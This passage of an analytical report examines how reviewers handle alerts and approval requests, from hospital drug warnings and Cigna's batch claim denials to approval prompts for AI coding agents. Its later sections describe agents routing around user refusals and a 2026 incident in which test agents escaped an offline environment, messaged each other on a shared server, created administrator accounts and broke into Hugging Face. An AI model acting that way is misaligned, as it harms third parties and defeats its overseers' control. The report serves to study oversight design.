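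At two Saudi hospitals, software produced about 4.4 million warnings for 5.1 million drug orders, and staff overrode 95% of the warnings, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Orders for inpatients averaged more than three warnings per drug.

### More reminders, fewer responses

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for the cause of this fatigue in the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The clinics' software showed drug warnings and reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. In a year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and accepted about 19% of them, and received nearly 1,000 drug warnings and accepted almost none.

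Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If that pattern holds, a clinician who gets five reminders per visit accepts each one about a third as often as a clinician who gets two (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and so accepts about 14% fewer in total.

About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how many illnesses the patients had, but this wasn't an experiment, and clinicians with many reminders may have differed in other ways.

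Ancker and colleagues tested whether people simply get used to a warning, however useful it is, by following six newly introduced reminders. Only one, for flu vaccination, lost acceptance after an early peak, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders are few, and an earlier study that they cite did find a decline, with responses to alerts about clinical trials falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. If people get used to warnings, a hospital should redesign them from time to time, but if repetition is the problem, it should send fewer.

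After clinicians overrode a drug warning for a patient, they overrode later repeats of it for the same patient 99.9% of the time. This could equally be inattention or good judgement. A doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has no reason to change her mind when she renews the prescription.

### Are the overrides mistakes?

Many overrides are correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined warnings about drug interactions at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers picked eight overrides at random from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 338 of the 496 (68%) appropriate.

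In 45 of the other 158, the combination of drugs put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure. In 34 the risk was serotonin syndrome, a reaction that can be fatal, and in 26 it was damage to the heart. The sample came from the most frequent overriders, so the share of bad overrides may have been different among other clinicians.

Poly and colleagues found that the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, depending partly on the type of warning. A 90% override rate could therefore reflect excellent practice or very dangerous practice. At the Saudi hospitals, the overrides that reviewers most often judged wrong involved drug allergies, where ignoring a warning can lead to anaphylactic shock.

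A doctor who correctly overrides a warning may not have read it. If nine in ten warnings are unnecessary, a doctor who dismisses all of them unread will be right nine times in ten.

### Why people miss rare things

Reviewers who do look can still miss what they are looking for, especially if it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which also lists many later experiments with the same pattern.

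The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies of radiologists in which more than a third of the missed cancers were in areas the radiologist never looked at directly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* points out that people can also get into the habit of pressing the button for "nothing here" and press it before they have finished looking.

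Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, who both search for very rare things. In North America, for example, breast screening finds a cancer in only three or four of every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those figures don't show how the rarity of targets affects miss rates. Measuring that effect would require testing the same people, or similar ones, when targets are common.

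Unlike an X-ray, a pending payment has fields that a reviewer can go through one at a time with a checklist, so she may miss fewer than 30% of the bad ones. But like an X-ray screener, she decides when to move on to the next item, however long the delay window is.

### What a filter's false alarms teach

An organisation with thousands of held actions will probably use software to flag the suspicious ones, so that people read only those. Suppose agents submit 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the software flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer then receives nine harmful actions and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged actions are harmful.

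The filter has cut the reviewer's reading by about 95%, and harmful actions are about 18 times as common in what remains. But 98% of the flags she sees are still false alarms. If she approved 50 flagged actions unread, there would be a 41% chance that none of them was harmful. She would notice the time saved that same afternoon, but if she had approved a harmful action, she might not find out for months.

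Ancker and colleagues mention a habit called probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it has been right. A reviewer who did this exactly would examine only nine of the 509 flagged actions. If she chose them at random, she would have an 85% chance of missing every harmful one. Real reviewers can do better by skimming for anything odd, but an attacker will try to make a harmful action look ordinary.

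Suppose she reads all 509 but misses 30% of the harmful ones, as people did in Wolfe's experiment when targets were about this rare. She would stop about six of the nine harmful actions that the filter flagged. The filter failed to flag one more, so nearly four of the ten would take effect.

A filter that caught all ten harmful actions would hardly change her experience, because 10 in 510 is still under 2%. Reducing the false alarms changes it much more, as this table shows for a filter that still catches 90% of harmful actions:

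| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged actions that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 509 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 109 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 47% |

A filter with fewer false alarms usually misses more harmful actions, but it can still be worth using. If the filter flagged only seven of the ten harmful actions, the reviewer would have to catch 90% of those to do as well as she did by catching 70% of nine. She might manage that with 19 actions to read, but probably not with 509.

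### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on these reviews at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which relies on a list of the diagnoses that justify each test or treatment. When the diagnosis on a claim doesn't match, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a doctor. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

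One denial was for a $350 vitamin D test ordered for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. Cigna rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Those who did appeal won about 80% of the time, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to 50 appeals and 40 reversals, and nobody would look again at the other 950. The 80% rate can't be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and can send new information when they do.

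Cigna called the coverage misleading. It said that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the system automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, that patients had already received their care, and that doctors had no incentive to deny claims. The 94% figure has no bearing on how doctors handled the other 6%, which are the claims in dispute. In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna told the court that its doctors checked the procedure, the diagnosis code and the relevant policy before signing. It also said that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate, but didn't give a different one there.

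Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their main claim and half of the original plaintiffs, but let the others argue that Cigna had breached its duty to run their benefit plans in their interest and had broken California's unfair competition law. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October they asked to represent a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027, so it has yet to decide how carefully the doctors reviewed the claims.

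### Fatigue, or a job that leaves no time to read?

If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors had no patient file to read and could sign 50 denials at once with a button, so even a rested and conscientious doctor could only have rubber-stamped them. Alert fatigue would not explain this, because a fatigued reviewer has the information but stops reading it.

A company might want this because it saves money. An ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without checking them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It added the test after estimating that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

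An organisation can check in advance whether its reviewers will have time to read what they approve by multiplying the number of items it expects by the time each takes to read, then comparing the result with the hours it is paying for. At one minute per claim, 300,000 denials would take 5,000 hours, or about 15 doctors working full time for two months. At 1.2 seconds each, they take 100 hours. Alan Muney, who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

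A doctor's signature after 1.2 seconds adds little except the appearance of medical review. Cigna's defenders could reply that a doctor has little to contribute when a claim has the wrong code, but in that case the signature is unnecessary. When the code doesn't settle the matter, someone needs to read the file. Cigna compares PxDx to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, which also rejects claims with the wrong diagnosis code. ProPublica responds that Medicare's automatic system doesn't reject claims on medical grounds.

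Rewards can lead reviewers to rubber-stamp decisions even when the file is available. Debby Day reviewed claims at Cigna for 15 years, including cases that nurses had already marked for denial. She told Rucker and Armstrong, in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, that the quickest way to finish a case was to agree with the nurse: "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers." According to Managed Healthcare Executive, she said Cigna used review speed to help decide raises and bonuses. Cigna replied that it didn't use the scores to track individual doctors, and Newser reports that the company called her a "disgruntled" former employee.

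Reviewers who read everything and disagree can also be punished for missing a target. A subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used software to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient would need. Its internal documents for 2023 set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, which leaves almost no room for a reviewer's own judgement.

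Organisations can also cause ordinary fatigue, since somebody chose the settings that gave the Saudi hospitals three warnings per drug. But fatigue and incentives not to read need different remedies. Cutting the number of warnings helps a doctor who would read them if there were fewer, but not a reviewer who loses her bonus by reading.

### What happens when hospitals send fewer warnings?

The most obvious remedy for fatigue is to remove useless warnings. When one children's hospital did this for warnings about drug interactions, the share that its pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%, so the share they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%, according to Ancker and colleagues.

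A lower override rate may not mean that reviewers are paying more attention. Suppose pharmacists receive 1,000 warnings and act on 70. If the hospital removes 500 warnings that they always override, they will still act on 70, and the override rate will fall from 93% to 86% without anyone reading more carefully. The pharmacists would save time, but to find out whether their attention improved, the hospital would have to compare their responses to the remaining warnings before and after the change.

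Clinicians at the Harvard-affiliated practices, which had screened out many unimportant warnings, accepted 40% of those that remained, compared with under 1% in Ancker and colleagues' clinics. The two groups had different patients and software, so screening may explain only part of the gap.

Deciding which warnings to remove is also difficult. van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found that switching off a warning for a whole hospital was risky because doctors differ in what they know and wards differ in how closely they monitor patients. A surgeon may learn something from a warning that a heart specialist finds obvious. A hospital could instead show the warning only to the surgeon, or only when nobody has ordered the blood test that makes the drug combination safe.

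Hospitals have also tried ranking warnings by severity, asking doctors to justify overriding the serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress warnings that a particular doctor always dismisses. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review published in July 2026, reports that only single-site studies have shown these approaches to be feasible. Suppressing warnings seems the most dangerous of the three, because it could hide some that the doctor is wrong to dismiss.

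Rarity has been harder to overcome. Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of images where targets were common and telling people how they had done, but it also made them report more targets that weren't there. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, offering different rewards for different targets improved the detection of rare ones, but a target's frequency still had a stronger effect than its reward.

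The timing of warnings is relatively easy to change. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed warnings that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Some also reported little fatigue from useless warnings because they had stopped relying on them. The reviewers who report the least fatigue in a survey could therefore be the ones who have stopped reading.

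## What do people do when an AI agent asks for approval?

Users of AI agents approve most of the actions that agents ask about, much as doctors override most of the drug warnings they see. When Anthropic introduced a new way to handle approvals in its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026, it reported that users approved 93% of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats that figure as a sign of fatigue, but many of those approvals were probably correct, as with the doctors' overrides.

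The 93% figure excludes actions that ran without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 62% of users have bypassed approvals altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals bypassed.

### How agents ask for approval

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code's original default is to ask before every shell command and file change. Other coding agents have different defaults. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the default rules for six agents' built-in file tools. Cursor could change any file without asking. OpenAI's Codex could change files in the project folder, but had to ask before reading files outside it and couldn't change them. Google's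 Gemini CLI asked before changing files in the project folder and couldn't access anything outside it.

An agent can instead ask the user to approve a whole plan before it starts. One approval then covers many actions, but the agent may depart from the plan when something unexpected happens. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

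Users can also set standing rules, such as always letting the agent read files and never letting it delete them. Many people make these rules one at a time, by choosing "always allow" on a prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent products and standing rules in 14. The paper warns that each "always allow" widens what an agent can do, and that the products have no systematic way to narrow it again.

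With automatic approval, the agent acts without asking. Claude Code's bypass mode removes the prompts. In its auto mode, a model decides whether each action can run. Anthropic launched auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and has since made it the default on four subscription plans. The user's standing rules apply first, except for permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code. If the agent keeps trying actions that the software flags as risky, the software prompts the user, according to Tessl's *Claude Code gets auto mode to cut approval fatigue*.

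OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent launched in January 2025, had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email, which paused the agent if the user left the page or became inactive. This keeps the user present, though they may not be reading the page.

The designs differ most in what happens when the user does nothing:

| Design | What the user decides | What happens if the user doesn't respond |
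|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | Whether the next action can go ahead | The agent waits |
| Plan approval | Whether the agent can start | The agent doesn't start |
| Standing rules | Which kinds of action to allow, ask about or forbid | The rule applies, and any action set to "ask" waits |
| Automatic approval | Nothing, unless the software refers an action to them | The action goes ahead |
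| Watch mode | When to step in | The agent pauses |
| Delay window | Whether to cancel | The action takes effect when the window closes |

### What carries over to a delay window?

A prompt stops the agent's work, so the user usually notices it sooner or later. A pending action in a delay window doesn't stop anything, so studies of prompts offer little evidence about whether users would notice it, but more about whether they would read and understand it. Someone who approves a deletion without reading the request on their screen is unlikely to look up the same deletion in a queue and cancel it. A delay also doesn't make it easier to see what a command will do.

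But a delay does remove one reason for careless approval. While a prompt is open, the agent does nothing until the user clicks. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeats the point of being faster. During a delay, the agent can do other work, and the reviewer can read the pending action when she has time. She can also ignore it, which takes even less effort than clicking "approve". No one seems to have directly compared how people respond to the same actions shown as prompts and as notices they can cancel.

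Automatic approval, like a delay window, lets an action proceed by default. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found that it had worked until 5 a.m. If the agent had needed approval for each command, it would have stopped at the first one and waited until morning, but a short delay window would have let it continue.

### Do experienced users pay less attention?

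In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic concludes that people stop approving each action in advance and step in when something needs correcting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, reporting that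 experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the two figures could also be consistent with a decline in attention if experienced users give the agent longer tasks. If a new user's turn contains five actions and an experienced user's contains 15, the new user interrupts once per 100 actions (5% ÷ 5) and the experienced user 0.6 times (9% ÷ 15). Some turns did get longer, with the longest one in a thousand growing from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months.

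People who reached high session counts may also have differed from other users from the start. The interruption figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. The figures also count interventions rather than reviews, and people sometimes interrupt only to give feedback.

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work. They then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about approvals. When an approval prompt appeared, 48% said they read it carefully, 34% said they skimmed it and 21% said they approved by default. About 34% said they had become less careful over time.

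The same survey offers some support for Anthropic's interpretation. Of its respondents, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, 52% said they check the result afterwards and 51% said they set limits in advance. But 40% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. The respondents volunteered for the survey and described their own behaviour, and people tend to overestimate how carefully they read.

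Attention also depends on the requested action. About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Deadlines can undo this extra care. One interviewee, describing work due in three hours, said, "I'm not going to read anything." So a delay window long enough for a calm reviewer may be too short for one with a deadline.

### Too many prompts

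Prompts can be so frequent that people switch them off. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents damaged or leaked files or could have done so. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Six reports involved both problems.

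In most of those 105 cases, the user had turned the prompts off, so nobody misread one. Zhong and colleagues explain that leaving them on can mean answering hundreds in a session. Their collection can't show how often agents cause damage, because few people report a session that went well, and 83 of the reports describe weaknesses that hadn't been shown to harm anyone. Besides user review, they counted the model's own errors as a contributing cause in 168 reports and failures in the software around the model in 218.

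The obvious remedy is to ask less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested two ways of doing this on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

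The first group answered a prompt for every action. For the second group, a language model let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten to the user. The third group first wrote its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Prompt for every action | Model screens the actions | Users write rules |
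|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved, when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All overreaching actions that ran | 40% | 46% | 60% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they got prompts for most decisions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, they had approved 133 themselves, and the other 15 ran because of an "allow" rule. They felt as much in control as the other groups.

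Selection may explain part of the 67%. People who distrusted one kind of action could set it to "never", which left more permissive people to answer the prompts about it. But this can't explain the last row of the table, which counts all overreaching actions, including those that never produced a prompt. Some people joined the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but Yan found a similar result without them. The study doesn't explain why the rule-writing group approved more.

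Some overreaching actions were harmless. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. They hadn't asked for the call but might have welcomed it. Permanently deleting an old work timesheet is harder to defend, but participants approved it in 35% to 59% of cases, depending on the group.

The model's screening, a form of triage, cut the number of prompts from 18 to ten and still referred all seven overreaching actions to the user. Participants spent an average of 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight, but they stopped no more of the overreaching actions. Triage can't help if people read a request and see nothing wrong with it. However, 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment can't show whether screening would help someone who gets hundreds.

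Auto mode makes most of the approval decisions itself. Anthropic says research by its own staff and several outside groups suggests this is safer than how a typical user handles prompts. But Anthropic sells the product, and it is easy to be safer than people who click through prompts. Yan also cites a stress test in which automated approval software missed some cases when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

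Wang and colleagues argue that a model can't fully replace the user, because it would need to know some things that only the user knows. Whether an agent repairing a website should read a password file depends on circumstances the user may never have mentioned. They add that, as of April 2026, none of their 21 products relied on a model to check actions against the user's intentions. This second argument is weaker now that auto mode is the default on several of Anthropic's plans. Their argument about missing knowledge still holds, but Yan's participants had that knowledge and approved many of the actions anyway.

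Narrower rules might let users settle more decisions in advance. Yan suggests that if a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the software could offer a rule allowing messages to that person only. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from tiredness or deadlines, so such a rule could make a careless habit permanent. Yan also suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user could cancel. This would be a delay window for someone already at the screen. Yan did not test either suggestion in the study.

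### Prompts that don't show what will happen

Reading a command carefully may not reveal what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an approval prompt for "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. When they asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a dense, multi-line script.

YoloFS, a file system proposed as a remedy, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can run a command, see which files it changed and undo the changes if they look wrong. At the end, the user reviews a list of the files the agent added, changed or deleted. The changes are blocked by default, but the agent can keep working while it waits for a decision.

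Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also did damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documents. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes, including those made by a deployment script that deleted the original source files. The real files were still safe because no user had accepted the changes. No people took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether a user would have caught what the agent missed.

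On 112 routine tasks, the agent needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about as often. A program answered the prompts in this test too, so the test measured the number of prompts, not how well anyone read them. YoloFS also can't undo an email or make an agent forget a password it has read. It asks before the agent reads files outside the project and blocks the read if nobody answers in time.

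Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, did test better prompts on people. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
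|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People with more information mainly refused more of the harmful requests. Between the top and bottom rows, approval of harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points, while approval of harmless ones fell by only six. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the estimated eight-point improvement is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 20-point improvement to a four-point deterioration.

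At the median times in the table, reviewing 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 with the consequence. The extra time would be reasonable for a few important actions a day, but someone with hundreds of prompts would probably stop reading the longer ones. The volunteers also knew their job was to judge requests, and half of those requests were harmful. Reviewers at work see far fewer harmful requests, which makes each one harder to catch.

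Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also state whether an action can be undone, and how. Many of their interviewees already considered this when deciding. The researchers based the recommendation on what people said they wanted, and didn't test whether this information would change their decisions.

### Harm that is visible only across several steps

Sometimes each action is acceptable on its own but the combination does harm. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse. Attackers can exploit this, and an agent can also cause the same harm by mistake.

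The consequence-based prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment was meant for this problem. It showed reviewers the user's instructions and a statement that the attachment contained data from the full invoices, with links to the steps that proved it. Reviewers approved 22 of 80 such requests with this prompt and 29 of 80 with the full log. When the harm was visible in a single step, they approved 7 of 40 requests with the prompt and 10 of 40 with the log. The drop in the approval rate was therefore about as large for these simpler requests as for the ones the prompt was designed for.

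Some of the harmful requests depended on a chain of earlier steps, and reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests with either prompt. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and propose a diagram or a step-by-step account instead, though they haven't tested either. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a real improvement.

Software could also follow the chain. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new file and compares the result with the user's instructions. In tests without people, one agent did something forbidden in 52 of 120 runs. Blocking whatever the monitor flagged or couldn't assess reduced that to six. The agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 100 out of 120 instead of 104. When the monitor's records had gaps, the agent completed only about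 77% of legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest sending the uncertain cases to a person, but didn't test that.

The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, but only 16 of 80 when the researchers removed its memory of the agent's earlier steps. An organisation that uses software to triage a delay queue therefore needs to give it those earlier steps as well as the pending action, or the software will miss most harm of this kind.

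Asking for approval at the right moments might also help. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end, when an early mistake can mean starting over. But preferring a design doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more harmful actions with it.

An agent that is refused one action may try to reach the same goal another way. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, an agent stopped asking and carried on in another way. The developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. Cancelling an action during a delay window has the same limitation. If an engineer cancels a database deletion, the agent may try to free up the space another way,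 perhaps by emptying the tables one at a time, and the delay may not cover that.

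## How long did AI agents' actions go unnoticed in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. The attack ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had got into its servers, but it didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

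The attack shows how long people took to look at activity that their own systems were recording. It can't show that a delay window failed, because nobody had put a mandatory delay on anything the agents did. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, gives many of the times to the minute and also covers several earlier episodes.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws, in an environment that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. OpenAI's test and training agents got their software from a shared internal server, and some began leaving each other messages there.

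### From the first message to the break-in

An agent posted the first message on a message board on 12 May, asking for a file it needed. Around 26 May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. But in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI's report doesn't explain what the team did with its discovery.

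On 26 June agents created two administrator accounts on the server. The next day a security tool raised an alert because agents were scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were also using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

The agents kept their administrator access for nearly nine days. They used the server so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July, and the people repairing it found an unauthorised account the next day. OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on the 8th (all times here are UTC), agents reached the internet again.

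The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Their last action came at 14:14 on Monday, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. About two-thirds of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed happened on Saturday and Sunday. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday, the company noticed between 40 and 58 hours after the agents first got in.

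OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On Sunday 19 July, a security tool raised an alert about a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in at Hugging Face.

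OpenAI took nine days to learn of the attack, which it discovered by following up an alert about something else. It would probably have found out eventually anyway, because Hugging Face's investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's server in their own records.

| What the agents did | Date | Who noticed, and when | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began leaving each other messages | 12 May | A team at OpenAI, around 26 May | August |
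| Probed Hugging Face for weaknesses | From 13 May | An outside researcher, in September | Partly in August, the rest in September |
| Created administrator accounts on the shared server | 26 June | OpenAI's responders, 5 July | August |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Broke into OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | OpenAI's responders, the same day | August |

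The second row has the longest lag. OpenAI reported in August that on 13 May an agent had used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that in September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that agents had also used two people's accounts to send oddly formatted files to the site, apparently to test its defences. He and others who reviewed the evidence stressed that there was no sign of a successful breach in May. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and privately told Hugging Face about his findings.

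Outsiders found other incidents, including activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. OpenAI acknowledged some of these only after others had reported them publicly. This table leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed yet, so its average lag is probably shorter than the true average.

### Did the alerts fail, or did the people reading them?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". These are two different mistakes, since a company can notice a warning and still fail to act on it.

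People read the alert of 27 June in time but accepted an innocent explanation for it, as Beanstalk's developers did when they saw the harmful proposal a day early. The explanation was partly true, since a hacking test does involve scanning networks. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI's report mentions no alert at OpenAI between 8 and 13 July for the attack on Hugging Face itself, and none for the probing in May. The simplest reading is that none fired, though OpenAI doesn't say so outright.

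Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nothing raised their priority or connected them while it was under way, according to noze's summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It is unclear from the summary whether anyone looked at the individual warnings that weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring eventually linked them. Part of the difficulty was that the agents' successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones, as Hugging Face explains in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

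There is no record of an alert going unopened in any of these cases. OpenAI's staff apparently investigated the 27 June alert the day it fired, took the server offline within hours on 5 July, and began stopping the agents about five and a half hours after the 19 July alert. All three days fell on a weekend, so OpenAI evidently had people on duty. When no alert fired, the activity went unnoticed for nine days to four months.

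Three alerts are too few to establish how reliably OpenAI's staff respond, and they are the three that turned out to matter. OpenAI's report doesn't include how many alerts its staff received or examined that summer, so nobody outside the company can calculate the share they reviewed.

### Would noticing earlier have prevented the attack?

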